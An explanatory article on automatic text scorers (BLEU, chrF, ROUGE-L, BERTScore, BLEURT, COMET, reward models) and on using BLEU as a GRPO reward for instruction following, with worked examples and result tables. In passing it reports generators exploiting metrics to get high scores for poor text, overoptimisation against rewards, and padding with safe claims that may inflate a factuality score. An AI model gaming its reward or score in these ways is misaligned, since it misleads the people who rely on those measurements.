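# When fixed text metrics outperform trained reward models

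## How generated text is scored

People who build programs that write translations, summaries, medical reports and answers to questions need to know how good the output is. Human readers give the most trustworthy judgements, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers also use automatic scorers, which take a generated text and return a number for its quality. Some scorers are *fixed metrics*, formulas with no parameters learned from data. For example, BLEU, published in 2002, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a *reference*, a model answer written by a person or a strong AI model. Other scorers are neural networks trained on many texts that people have rated or compared, so that their scores resemble the human judgements.

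Learned scorers usually agree with people better than fixed metrics do. In *BLEURT*, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) introduced one such scorer and tested it on 2017 data from WMT, an annual machine translation conference that also runs a competition for scorers. On translations from seven languages into English, BLEURT's rank correlation with human ratings averaged 0.625, where 1 would mean the same order as the humans and 0 no relation. The fixed metrics chrF++ and BLEU averaged 0.396 and 0.324, respectively.

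On some tasks, though, a fixed metric matches or beats a trained scorer, either as a judge of finished text or as the reward for training a generator. A comparison that the fixed metric wins is a *reversal*. Many reported reversals are partial (a near-tie, a win in only one translation direction, or a win on only one of several quality measures). Readers need to know what each scorer computes, which texts it takes as input and what the experimenters measured to interpret these results.

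### Fixed metrics

An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words. BLEU starts from n-gram precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Each n-gram in the reference can match only once, so an output consisting of "the" five times earns one match out of five against a reference with a single "the". Precision alone would reward very short outputs, which is why BLEU multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP. With $p_n$ for the precision at length n, $w_n$ for its weight, c for the length of the output and r for the length of the reference,

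$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \log p_n\Big),\qquad \text{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & c\le r.\end{cases}$$

N is normally 4 and the weights are equal, so the exponential is the geometric mean of the four precisions. If any precision is zero, the whole score is zero. This seldom matters in the original design, because BLEU pools the matches over a whole test set before dividing, but it is a serious problem for single sentences, so users add a small smoothing term. BLEU can also use several references at once, crediting each n-gram up to its highest count in any one reference and taking r from the reference closest in length to the generated text (Chang, Kim et al., *BLEUBERI*, 2025).

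The metric chrF applies a similar idea to characters, so that a wrong word ending costs only part of a word. It averages character n-gram precision P and recall R (the share of the reference's n-grams that the output contains) over all lengths from 1 to N, and combines them:

$$\text{chrF}_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{P\cdot R}{\beta^2 P + R}.$$

Language Weaver's *chrF (character n-gram F-score)*, a documentation page for translation software, lists N = 6 and β = 2 as the usual settings. This β value weights recall above precision. The variant chrF++ adds single words and word pairs.

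ROUGE-L, a standard metric for summaries, looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS) of output and reference: the longest list of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of the output gives a precision, dividing by the length of the reference gives a recall, and the F1 score is their harmonic mean:

$$P=\frac{\text{LCS}}{c},\qquad R=\frac{\text{LCS}}{r},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

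Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. A program fills in a table D, where D(i, j) is the distance between the first i units of the output a and the first j units of the reference b:

$$D(i,j)=\min\{\,D(i{-}1,j)+1,\; D(i,j{-}1)+1,\; D(i{-}1,j{-}1)+[a_i\neq b_j]\,\}.$$

The bracket equals 1 if the two units differ and 0 if they match, and the first row and column contain 0, 1, 2 and so on. The units can be words or characters. Unlike with the other metrics, a lower score is better. Translation researchers often divide the number of edits by the number of words in the reference.

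### One reference, two candidates

Suppose the reference sentence for a chest X-ray report is "the heart size is normal". Candidate A, "heart size is normal", omits "the" but is still true. Candidate B, "the heart size is not normal", is false and could send a patient for needless tests.

This example uses BLEU with only unigrams and bigrams. All four words and all three bigrams of A occur in the reference, so both precisions are 1. A has four words and the reference has five, so the brevity penalty lowers A's score to $e^{1-5/4}=0.78$. B matches the reference on five of its six words and three of its five bigrams (all but "is not" and "not normal"). B is longer than the reference and has no brevity penalty, so its score is $\sqrt{5/6\times 3/5}=\sqrt{0.5}=0.71$, which is lower than A's.

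ROUGE-L reverses the ranking and scores B slightly above A. The longest common subsequence of A and the reference has four words, so A has a precision of 4/4, a recall of 4/5 and an F1 of 0.89. B contains the entire reference in order, with one word inserted, so its precision is 5/6, its recall 5/5 and its F1 10/11, or 0.91. Edit distance gives the two the same score, because A needs one insertion and B one deletion. Counting characters instead of words also produces a tie, since "the" and "not" have the same length.

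| Scorer | A (true) | B (false) | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, n = 1 to 2 | 0.78 | 0.71 | A |
| BLEU, n = 1 to 4 | 0.78 | 0.54 | A |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.89 | 0.91 | B |
| chrF, β = 2, ignoring spaces | 0.86 | 0.90 | B |
| chrF, β = 1, ignoring spaces | 0.91 | 0.86 | A |
| Edit distance in words | 1 | 1 | neither |

The two chrF rows differ only in β. A is missing a word, which lowers recall, and B has an extra word, which lowers precision, so the weight on recall determines which scores higher. None of these formulas represents negation. BLEU ranks the two correctly because "not" happens to break two bigrams, but it fails on a slightly different true sentence. "Heart size normal", which a radiologist might well dictate, has a bigram precision of 1/2 and a heavy brevity penalty, and scores 0.36, about half of what the false B gets. A fixed metric's win on such reports is therefore weak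 evidence that it captures medical meaning, since the win depends on which errors the generators make and how closely their phrasing matches the references.

### Scorers that contain a language model

Word matching also fails on paraphrase. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, give the reference "people like foreign cars", for which BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". Their remedy passes both texts through BERT, a language model that turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers (an embedding) that depends on the words around it. BERTScore then pairs every token of the reference with the most similar token of the output, and the reverse. With embeddings $\mathbf{x}_i$ for the reference x and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$ for the output $\hat{x}$, all scaled to length 1,

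$$R=\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_i \max_j \mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j,\qquad P=\frac{1}{|\hat{x}|}\sum_j \max_i \mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j,$$

and the final score is again the harmonic mean. This is a *frozen-embedding metric*: the language model learned from ordinary text, never from judgements of quality. (Human ratings did enter at one point, when Zhang and colleagues used them to choose which layer of the network to read.) Synonyms no longer hurt much. Negation can still slip through. In candidate B the word "not" supplies only one sixth of the precision, and the other five words have near-perfect partners, although their embeddings shift a little in its company.

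A *trained metric* learns how to score text. BLEURT feeds the reference and the output together into BERT and adds a final layer that predicts a human rating. Sellam and colleagues trained it to minimise the squared difference between prediction and rating. Since ratings are scarce, they first pre-trained the network on about 6.5 million artificially damaged or paraphrased sentences from Wikipedia. The targets in that phase included the sentences' scores on three fixed metrics, BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore.

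COMET, the best-known trained metric for translation, uses the source text as well as the reference. In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) encode the source, the output and the reference separately. They then compute the products and differences between the output's embedding and the other two, and pass these features to a small network that predicts the human rating. They trained one version on how much editing each translation needed, and another on errors marked by annotators, with a major error counting five times as much as a minor one and a critical error ten times. A further version was trained on pairs of translations, so that the better translation's embedding would be closer to those of the source and reference than the worse one's. A reference-free version omits the reference from the input, according to *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024).

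*Reward models* come from another line of work. They usually cover many tasks at once, and their purpose is to supply the signal for reinforcement learning, in which a generator produces outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt x and record which they prefer, y⁺ over y⁻. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability of that choice, and training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability:

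$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If both answers score the same, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores higher by 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt does not change the probability or the loss. A raw reward of 3.4, for example, therefore has no meaning by itself.

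*Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) sorts translation metrics in much the same way, and adds *LLM judges*, which are general language models that users simply prompt to grade a text.

| Scorer | What it reads | What it learned from human quality judgements |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, chrF, ROUGE-L, edit distance | output, reference | nothing |
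| BERTScore | output, reference | nothing, apart from the choice of layer |
| BLEURT | output, reference | ratings |
| COMET | source, output, reference | ratings or rankings |
| Reference-free COMET | source, output | ratings |
| Reward model | prompt, output | preferences between pairs |
| LLM judge | prompt, output, sometimes a reference | whatever its general training contained |

The middle column matters at least as much as the last one. A typical reward model has no reference. Given only the request for a report and the sentence "the heart size is not normal", it cannot determine that the heart was normal, however many preferences it was trained on. BLEU is far cruder, but it compares the text with a correct answer. When BLEU does well against a reward model, the comparison therefore tests both the effect of using a formula instead of training and the effect of having a reference.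 Comparing BLEU with BLEURT removes the second difference, because both use a reference.

Sellam and colleagues also noted a drawback of learning from ratings. A trained metric can fit the ratings closely, but it relies on new texts resembling those that the raters saw. Because subjects change and generators improve, a metric trained on output from 2015 may fail to tell apart the best systems of 2019. A fixed formula has no training data for new texts to differ from.

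### Three uses of a scorer, three ways to win

People use scorers to judge finished text, to choose among candidates and to train generators. "Outperforms" means something different in each case.

For judging finished text, the simplest measure is *human agreement*: the share of output pairs in which the scorer prefers the output that people preferred. Guessing gives 50%. Translation researchers more often report a rank correlation in the style of the statistician Maurice Kendall. Rei and colleagues use the form

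$$\tau=\frac{\text{Concordant}-\text{Discordant}}{\text{Concordant}+\text{Discordant}},$$

where a pair is concordant if the scorer gives the better translation the higher score, and discordant otherwise, ties included. This is human agreement on another scale, since an agreement rate of a corresponds to τ = 2a − 1. For English into German, BLEU's τ of 0.248 means that it picked the better translation in 62% of pairs, and the 0.427 of COMET's ranking version means 71%.

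A scorer's agreement with human ratings also depends on what it ranks. At *segment level* it scores single sentences or passages. At *system level* it ranks whole translation systems by their average scores, and averaging largely cancels the errors on individual sentences. In the 2018 WMT data for German into English, Zhang and colleagues found that BLEU's averages for 16 systems had a Pearson correlation (a measure of how nearly two sets of numbers lie on a straight line) of 0.971 with the human scores, compared with 0.999 for BERTScore. On single sentences from the same competition, Sellam and colleagues measured a Kendall correlation of 0.316 for BLEU and 0.422 for the best BERTScore variant. Pearson and Kendall correlations are not on the same scale, but the system-level results alone would make BLEU look nearly as good as BERTScore.

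The second use is selection, in which a generator writes, say, ten candidates and the scorer picks one. Only the quality of the chosen candidate matters, so agreement over all pairs can be badly misleading. If a scorer orders ten candidates perfectly except that it places the worst one first, it gets 36 of the 45 pairs right, an agreement of 80%, yet it picks the worst text every time. Another scorer that always finds the best candidate but orders the other nine at random averages 60% agreement, even though it is perfect for selection. Selection also tends to happen when no reference exists, which rules out BLEU and similar metrics unless the system uses its other candidates as substitute references.

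In the third use, the scorer's output is the reward in reinforcement learning. The scorer is then judged by the quality of the generator it helps train, which human readers, LLM judges or benchmark tests must assess. A rise in the training reward is weak evidence of quality, because training is designed to increase that reward.

A scorer that judges texts well may not train a generator well. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give two reasons. First, accuracy, their term for agreement with humans, depends only on how a scorer ranks outputs, while training also depends on how far apart their scores are. Second, benchmarks measure accuracy on outputs from various other models, whereas in training the scorer is applied only to the current generator's outputs, which may look quite different. A third reason is that training, unlike judging finished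 texts, pushes the generator towards whatever the scorer overrates. Past some point, the generator's score keeps rising while real quality falls, which is called overoptimisation. Conversely, a scorer that trains a good generator may be mediocre at judging texts from other sources.

### How GRPO turns scores into training

Several recent experiments with fixed metrics as rewards use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath* to train a model for mathematics. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second large network to predict how much reward to expect, and credits an output for exceeding the prediction. GRPO drops that network. For each prompt the generator samples a group of G outputs, the scorer gives them rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and each output's *advantage* is its reward relative to the group:

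$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{s},$$

where μ is the average of the group's rewards and s is their standard deviation. Training then raises the probability of every token in outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. The training objective caps how much any one update can gain from changing a token's probability, and a penalty keeps the generator close to a reference model, usually the generator as it was before this training.

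Suppose four answers have BLEU scores of 0.10, 0.14, 0.18 and 0.30. The mean is 0.18 and the standard deviation is 0.075, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. A reward model that gave the same answers 1.0, 1.4, 1.8 and 3.0 would produce identical advantages. Only the order and relative spacing within the group matter, so it does no harm that BLEU scores for free-form answers are low or that reward models have no fixed scale. Four equal scores give no signal, but four scores that differ only in the third decimal place produce advantages as large as any others, whether the difference reflects quality or noise. Because GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, it often runs with many more samples per prompt than PPO, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. Shao and colleagues drew 64 for each question.

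The method can use rewards from any source, including a formula. Shao and colleagues used a reward model and noted that comparing outputs within a group suits such models, which are themselves trained on comparisons.

### From metrics to reward models and back

Using a metric as a reward is an older idea than the reward model, as *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) recounts. Text generators normally learn to predict the next word of a correct text from the correct words before it. In use, they continue from their own words, and researchers score the results with BLEU or ROUGE, which played no part in training. From about 2016, several groups tried to close this gap by using reinforcement learning to train translation, captioning and summarisation systems directly on such metrics. The systems learned to exploit the word counts and produced disfluent text that scored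 well. To limit this, researchers mixed in the ordinary training objective, and later turned to metrics that compare meaning, which reduced the problem. BLEURT, one such metric, was introduced in 2020 and used as a training reward in 2021.

Reward models developed separately from text metrics, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. This work began in 2017 with games and simulated robots, reached summarisation in 2020, and extended to general instructions in 2022 with OpenAI's InstructGPT. Reward models were appealing because they do not need a reference answer, and few requests to a chatbot come with one. Gehrmann finds that citations between the metric and reward model communities make up less than a tenth of the papers they cite, although both build programs that take in a text and return a score. Gehrmann sees breadth as the main difference, since metrics specialise in a task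 or a quality and reward models cover many.

Simple rewards came back into use in mathematics, where a program can check a final answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a version of GRPO that uses no reward model: the reward is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the known solution and 0 otherwise. Most writing can't be checked this way. But by 2025 strong language models could supply a decent reference for almost any request at little cost, which removed one of the old objections to BLEU, a metric that needs a reference for comparison. Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward for training models to follow general instructions.

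## Instruction following: BLEU against two reward models

Chang and colleagues compared BLEU with reward models twice, first to score finished chatbot answers and then as the reward for training three language models. BLEU came close to the reward models both times but beat them only on some measures. Even the near-ties are surprising, because a request such as "suggest four headlines" has countless good answers, many of which share little wording with any given reference.

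### Agreement with human votes

The answers came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a request to two language models and vote for the better answer. Chang and colleagues dropped ties, very short texts and texts of more than 512 tokens, then drew a random sample. Chatbot Arena has no reference answers, so the team had nine language models write them. Some of these models refused certain requests, which left 889 pairs of answers.

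Chang and colleagues compared BLEU with two Skywork reward models, with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters. These ranked 11th and 4th, respectively, on RewardBench, a leaderboard that measures how well reward models pick the better answer. The comparison also included a rule that always picks the longer answer.

| Scorer | Human agreement |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
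| Longer answer wins | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| 8B reward model | 76.7% |
| 27B reward model | 77.6% (75.6% in the paper's introduction) |

The two figures for the larger reward model contradict each other, and Chang and colleagues kept both in their latest revision, from October 2025. BLEU with five references is therefore either 3.4 or 1.4 points behind that model. With 889 pairs, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance could easily produce the smaller gap and might produce the larger one. BLEU nearly matches the reward models, but they are ahead whichever figure is correct.

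BLEU's lead of nine points over the length rule is much too large to be chance. The lead matters because people tend to prefer longer answers, and BLEU's brevity penalty could have made it mostly a measure of length. Chang and colleagues tested the brevity penalty and the n-gram precision separately, and neither reached high agreement alone. One of their examples, a request for the world's population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English, shows how the precision helps. The answer with the higher BLEU score gained from its Ukrainian and English headings and the figure 6.1, all of which also appeared in the reference, so word overlap captured both the required format and the fact.

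### What the references contribute

BLEU's agreement depends heavily on which model writes the reference. BLEU does worse than the length rule with references from Qwen2.5-0.5B, but its agreement exceeds 72% with a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o.

A strong writer can still produce poor references for BLEU. Gemini 2.5 Pro's references were on average 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Across the reference writers, Chang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.78 between this length difference and BLEU's agreement with people. They suspect that long texts contain so many unmatched n-grams that the useful matches no longer stand out.

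The brevity penalty is probably part of the problem too. Suppose two answers have 100 and 120 words. Against a 160-word reference, their penalties are 0.55 and 0.72, which gives the longer answer a moderate advantage. Against a 450-word reference, the penalties are 0.030 and 0.064, so the longer answer's multiplier is more than twice as large, regardless of content. With very long references, BLEU therefore behaves much more like the length rule.

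Agreement rose as Chang and colleagues added references, up to five, but they changed the mix of writers as well as the number. The two-reference version used Gemini and DeepSeek-V3, and later versions added o4-mini, then Claude, then Qwen-Max. Some of the rise may therefore come from adding better writers, or from giving BLEU a reference closer in length to the answer. BLEU already passes 72% with Claude's reference alone, so the other four writers add at most about two points.

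With a Claude reference, ROUGE-L and BERTScore agreed with voters about as often as BLEU did, which suggests that a good reference matters more than the particular formula. Chang and colleagues also put BLEU and a reward model on a common scale and averaged their scores. The average agreed with voters more often than either score alone, so the two scorers must make partly different mistakes. This is expected, because only BLEU compares the response with a reference answer.

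In a larger analysis of 18,219 pairs, with Claude as the only reference writer, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code. It did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where two equivalent expressions may share few symbols. Its standard tokenizer also handles equations and languages written without spaces between words badly.

### Training with BLEU as the reward

For the training experiment, Chang and colleagues took 50,000 English requests with answers from Tulu 3, a public training collection. They favoured writing tasks because BLEU scores had matched human judgments well on them. People wrote 45.2% of the answers, and language models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest.

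They used the base models Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have learned to continue text but have not had the official training that turns them into assistants. Each model answered the requests in the pool, and the 5,000 requests on which its answers had the lowest BLEU scores became its training set. During GRPO, the model wrote eight answers of at most 512 tokens to each request. The reward was either BLEU against the Tulu 3 answer or the score from the 8-billion-parameter reward model. Training with the 27-billion-parameter reward model would have taken too much compute. One pass over the 5,000 requests took 1,250 training steps.

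Llama needed an extra stage because its base version could barely handle chat-style requests. Chang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on the entire pool, training it to predict the reference answers word by word. Llama had therefore already trained on the references for its 5,000 requests when the BLEU training began.

The four benchmarks were MT-Bench (80 multi-turn questions), two versions of ArenaHard (500 difficult requests each), and WildBench (1,024 requests from real users). GPT-4.1 mini graded the answers. The table gives each model's average over the four benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 100, and includes plain fine-tuning on the same 5,000 references for comparison.

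| Model | Before | Fine-tuning, one pass | Fine-tuning, 1,250 steps | BLEU reward | 8B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.8 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 37.7 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

The reward model scores higher on both Qwen models, while BLEU scores 0.6 points higher on Llama. BLEU's improvement over the starting point is 89% of the reward model's on Qwen2.5-7B but only 61% on Qwen2.5-3B. Chang and colleagues describe the two as "on par", which fits the 7B result better than the 3B result.

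Results on the individual benchmarks are also mixed. On Qwen2.5-7B, BLEU's whole deficit comes from MT-Bench, the smallest test, where it scores 70.8 to the reward model's 76.8. BLEU wins narrowly on WildBench (65.4 to 64.9) and the newer ArenaHard (12.8 to 12.2). On Qwen2.5-3B it loses all four benchmarks. On Llama it wins three, although two of these wins are on ArenaHard, where neither method scores much above 10. In total, BLEU wins five of the twelve comparisons. Chang and colleagues give one score for each set-up, without error ranges, so differences of half a point are weak evidence either way.

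On WildBench's creative tasks, training with BLEU worked about as well as training with the reward model, or better, though creative writing might seem the hardest case for a reward based on a single reference. Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7 with BLEU and 67.2 with the reward model, while Llama scored 66.4 with BLEU and 63.3 with the reward model.

BLEU also saves some computing. The fastest implementation scores an answer about 48 times as quickly as the 8-billion-parameter reward model. The saving over a full training run is much smaller, because the model being trained still has to generate all the answers. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reran the method and measured 122 seconds per training step with BLEU and 132 with a reward model. Creating missing references also costs money. Chang and colleagues spent about $352 on extra synthetic references for their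 pool of 50,000 requests.

### Factual claims and human readers

BLEU's clearest win is on factual accuracy. Chang and colleagues measured it with VeriScore, a program that extracts the checkable claims from an answer and uses a language model to compare each one with web search results. If an answer contains |C| claims and the search results support S of them, then

$$P=\frac{S}{|C|},\qquad R=\min\Big(\frac{S}{K},1\Big),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

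Precision P is the share of an answer's claims that are supported. Recall R measures whether the answer contains at least K supported claims, where K is the typical number for that set of questions. An answer with no supported claims scores zero. The evaluation covered only the Qwen2.5-7B models, on 200 questions from FreshQA and 100 each from LongFact and AskHistorians.

| Questions | K | Fine-tuning | 8B reward model | BLEU reward |
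|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 32 | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians | 21 | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |
| FreshQA | 4 | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |

BLEU beats the reward model on LongFact and AskHistorians and ties with it on FreshQA. BLEU's precision is higher by 3.3 points on LongFact, 4.4 on AskHistorians and 7.9 on FreshQA. On FreshQA, the reward model makes up the difference with higher recall, but its answers are nearly twice as long as BLEU's, so longer answers can't explain BLEU's advantage in precision there.

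However, VeriScore does not check whether an answer is right. One question asked for the age of the world's oldest verified living person. Both models named Kane Tanaka, who had already died, and both gave a wrong birth date. VeriScore rejected most of the claims in the reward-model version's answer but only a few in the BLEU version's, which had added safe statements, such as that Tanaka had lived through the First World War. VeriScore also split the BLEU version's single mention of the Great Depression into two claims, accepting one and rejecting the other. Some of BLEU's advantage could therefore come from safe padding, and the scores are noisy.

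Still, word matching could plausibly help with facts, because a wrong name or number breaks an exact match but may barely change a score based on similarity of meaning. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) gives the example of "New York City" and "Los Angeles", which have similar embeddings but are different answers. The paper bases its reward on how closely one instruction resembles another, and word-overlap formulas worked better for this comparison than embeddings or language models did.

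Chang and colleagues also ran a human evaluation, because an LLM judge might miss the tricks that a BLEU-trained model had learned. Two people compared 120 pairs of answers from the Qwen2.5-7B models, 30 from each benchmark, without knowing which model had written which, and they could declare a tie. Both had co-authored the paper, but neither had helped set up the task or seen any outputs before.

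The first reader judged the BLEU version at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the second in 52.5%. These percentages count every tie in BLEU's favour, so two equally good models would score above 50%. The second reader preferred the reward-model version in 57 pairs, and the other 63 were BLEU wins or ties. BLEU came out ahead with this reader only if fewer than six of those 63 were ties. Both readers had a clear preference in 63 pairs (coincidentally the same number), and their agreement on these was only fair, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.34, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The evaluation makes it unlikely that BLEU training badly damaged the answers, but it is too small to establish that the two models are equal.

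### Is BLEU training a form of distillation?

More than half of the Tulu 3 references came from language models, and BLEU rewards resemblance to the references. The BLEU-trained models may have improved simply through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. If so, fine-tuning directly on the references should do about as well.

After one pass over the 5,000 references, fine-tuning on them trails BLEU on both Qwen models but beats both BLEU and the reward model on Llama. One pass of fine-tuning takes far fewer training steps than one pass of GRPO, so Chang and colleagues also fine-tuned each model for 1,250 steps, the same number as GRPO. Fine-tuning then beat BLEU by 1.2 points on Qwen2.5-7B and by 3.9 on Qwen2.5-3B, and came within 0.1 on Llama. It also beat the reward model on Qwen2.5-3B. Chang and colleagues note that no comparison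 between such different training methods is entirely fair, but anyone who has the references could get similar benchmark scores without reinforcement learning.

The BLEU-trained models did more than copy the references. The BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B began 27.1% of its answers with "Certainly!", and the smaller Qwen model did so in 51.6% of its answers, while fewer than 1% of the references contain the word. The reward-model versions similarly tended to begin with "Sure!". Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a tendency Qwen already had. BLEU training also produced shorter and less repetitive answers than fine-tuning did.

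Distillation should also work better with stronger writers. To test this, Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on only the 1,000 hardest requests and varied the source of the references. They also tried other rewards and other selections of requests at the same scale.

| Reward | References | Requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Tulu 3 | hardest | 45.3 |
| BLEU | five sources | hardest | 44.2 |
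| BERTScore | five sources | hardest | 44.2 |
| 8B reward model | none | hardest | 44.1 |
| BLEU + reward model | Tulu 3 | hardest | 43.9 |
| BLEU | o4-mini | hardest | 42.9 |
| BLEU | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | hardest | 42.4 |
| BLEU | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | hardest | 41.9 |
| BLEU and ROUGE-L, harmonic mean | five sources | hardest | 41.6 |
| BLEU | DeepSeek-V3 | hardest | 41.2 |
| BLEU | Tulu 3 | random | 40.7 |
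| BLEU | Tulu 3 | medium | 38.8 |
| BLEU | Gemini 2.5 Pro | hardest | 34.6 |
| No training | | | 34.3 |
| BLEU | Tulu 3 | easiest | 33.4 |

A model's strength is a poor predictor of how well its references work. References from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model, worked almost as well as Claude's and slightly better than DeepSeek-V3's. Gemini ranked first on Chatbot Arena at the time, but its references produced almost no improvement. They averaged 670 tokens for these requests, while the model being trained could write at most 512, so any answer scored against a reference of average length incurred the brevity penalty. The mixed Tulu 3 references worked best, better than references from five sources combined.

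Chang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.34 between each writer's agreement with people in the first experiment and the quality of the model trained on its references. They call this moderately strong, but with five writers it is hardly evidence of any relationship. Averaging BLEU with the reward model improved agreement with voters but did not improve training, where the average did slightly worse as a reward than either scorer alone.

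*RLSR* (2025) also compares fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, where the reward is embedding similarity to a reference answer. It uses 100,000 examples from each of two instruction collections and reports that reinforcement learning does better. A reference may therefore be more useful for scoring a model's outputs than as a text to imitate, at least with some rewards and amounts of data. The equal-steps results for BLEU do not show this advantage.

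### Choosing requests by their BLEU scores

The choice of requests had a larger effect than the choice of reward. The BLEU-trained model's average fell from 45.3 to 40.7 when it was trained on 1,000 random requests instead of the 1,000 hardest. With the easiest requests it fell to 33.4, below the untrained model, although Chang and colleagues write that BLEU training helped at every level of difficulty. When a request has a low BLEU score, the base model has often failed to follow it at all. For example, when asked for headlines about a bio-energy discovery, untrained Qwen wrote a programming exercise about baskets of fruit. On such requests, BLEU can easily separate a relevant answer from an irrelevant one. When all eight answers are reasonable, GRPO still turns small differences in wording into large advantages.

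Selecting requests by BLEU could have put the reward model at a disadvantage. To check this, Chang and colleagues also trained with the reward model on the 5,000 requests where it scored the base model's answers lowest. The averages were 45.8 on Qwen2.5-7B, 35.4 on Qwen2.5-3B and 27.8 on Llama, compared with 45.9, 36.2 and 31.6 on the requests selected by BLEU. None of the three models improved, and Llama's average was 3.8 points lower. Selecting by BLEU therefore does not seem to have disadvantaged the reward model, but it was essential for training with BLEU.

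With 1,000 training requests, BLEU beats the reward model by a small margin, 45.3 to 44.1, but with 5,000 the reward model leads 45.9 to 44.6. If these differences are more than noise, BLEU provides most of its benefit within a few hundred steps, while the reward model remains useful for longer.

Later tests have been less favourable to BLEU. On 10,000 randomly chosen requests, Jiang and colleagues found that BLEU scored below a newer Skywork reward model by 5.0 points on Qwen2.5-3B and 5.7 on Qwen2.5-7B. It also scored below plain fine-tuning, by 2.9 and 4.7 points. These results do not directly contradict those of Chang and colleagues, who used different references and benchmarks. The gap between BLEU and the reward model is about as large as the 4.6 points that BLEU lost in the original experiment when random requests replaced hard ones. Parity between the two probably depends on selecting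 hard requests, and perhaps also on using an older reward model.

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) evaluates the BLEU-trained models that Chang and colleagues released. The Llama version scored about 13 points lower on open-ended tasks than a Llama model trained with a strong reward model. The two training recipes differed in more than the reward, including whether the model reasoned before answering. When Chang and colleagues required their own model to reason first, its average fell from 45.3 to 38.6.

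### Random rewards

A model may improve during reinforcement learning even if its reward is meaningless. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and rewarding each answer at random. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. It rose by 24.1 points when they rewarded answers that matched a chosen wrong solution, and by 13.8 when they rewarded any answer that put something in the required box.

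Over many updates, random rewards can make choices that a model already favours still more common, even though each answer's expected advantage is zero. In a revised version of their paper, Shao, Li and colleagues trace this effect to the cap that GRPO places on changes in a token's probability. The cap is proportional to the current probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.90 can't reach the upper limit of 1.08, so the cap never stops an increase, but it does stop decreases at 0.72. A token with probability 0.02 is capped in both directions, at 0.024 and 0.016.

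Qwen2.5-Math-7B already favoured writing solutions as Python code, without running it. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90% during training. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and the others 28.0%. If those rates had stayed the same, even a complete switch to code would have raised accuracy only from 49.4% to 60.9%, about half of the improvement with random rewards. The increase in code is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

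Other researchers disagree about the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduces the gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and attributes such results to contamination, the leaking of test problems into Qwen's earlier training data. It also notes that mismatched prompt formats probably made Qwen's starting accuracy look too low. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its own training problems do not overlap with Qwen's, and that random rewards mainly change how widely the model spreads its probability over possible outputs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that when prompts were made of random tokens, the outcome of random-reward training differed sharply depending on whether a mathematics instruction accompanied them. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so sensitivity to random rewards is not limited to Qwen.

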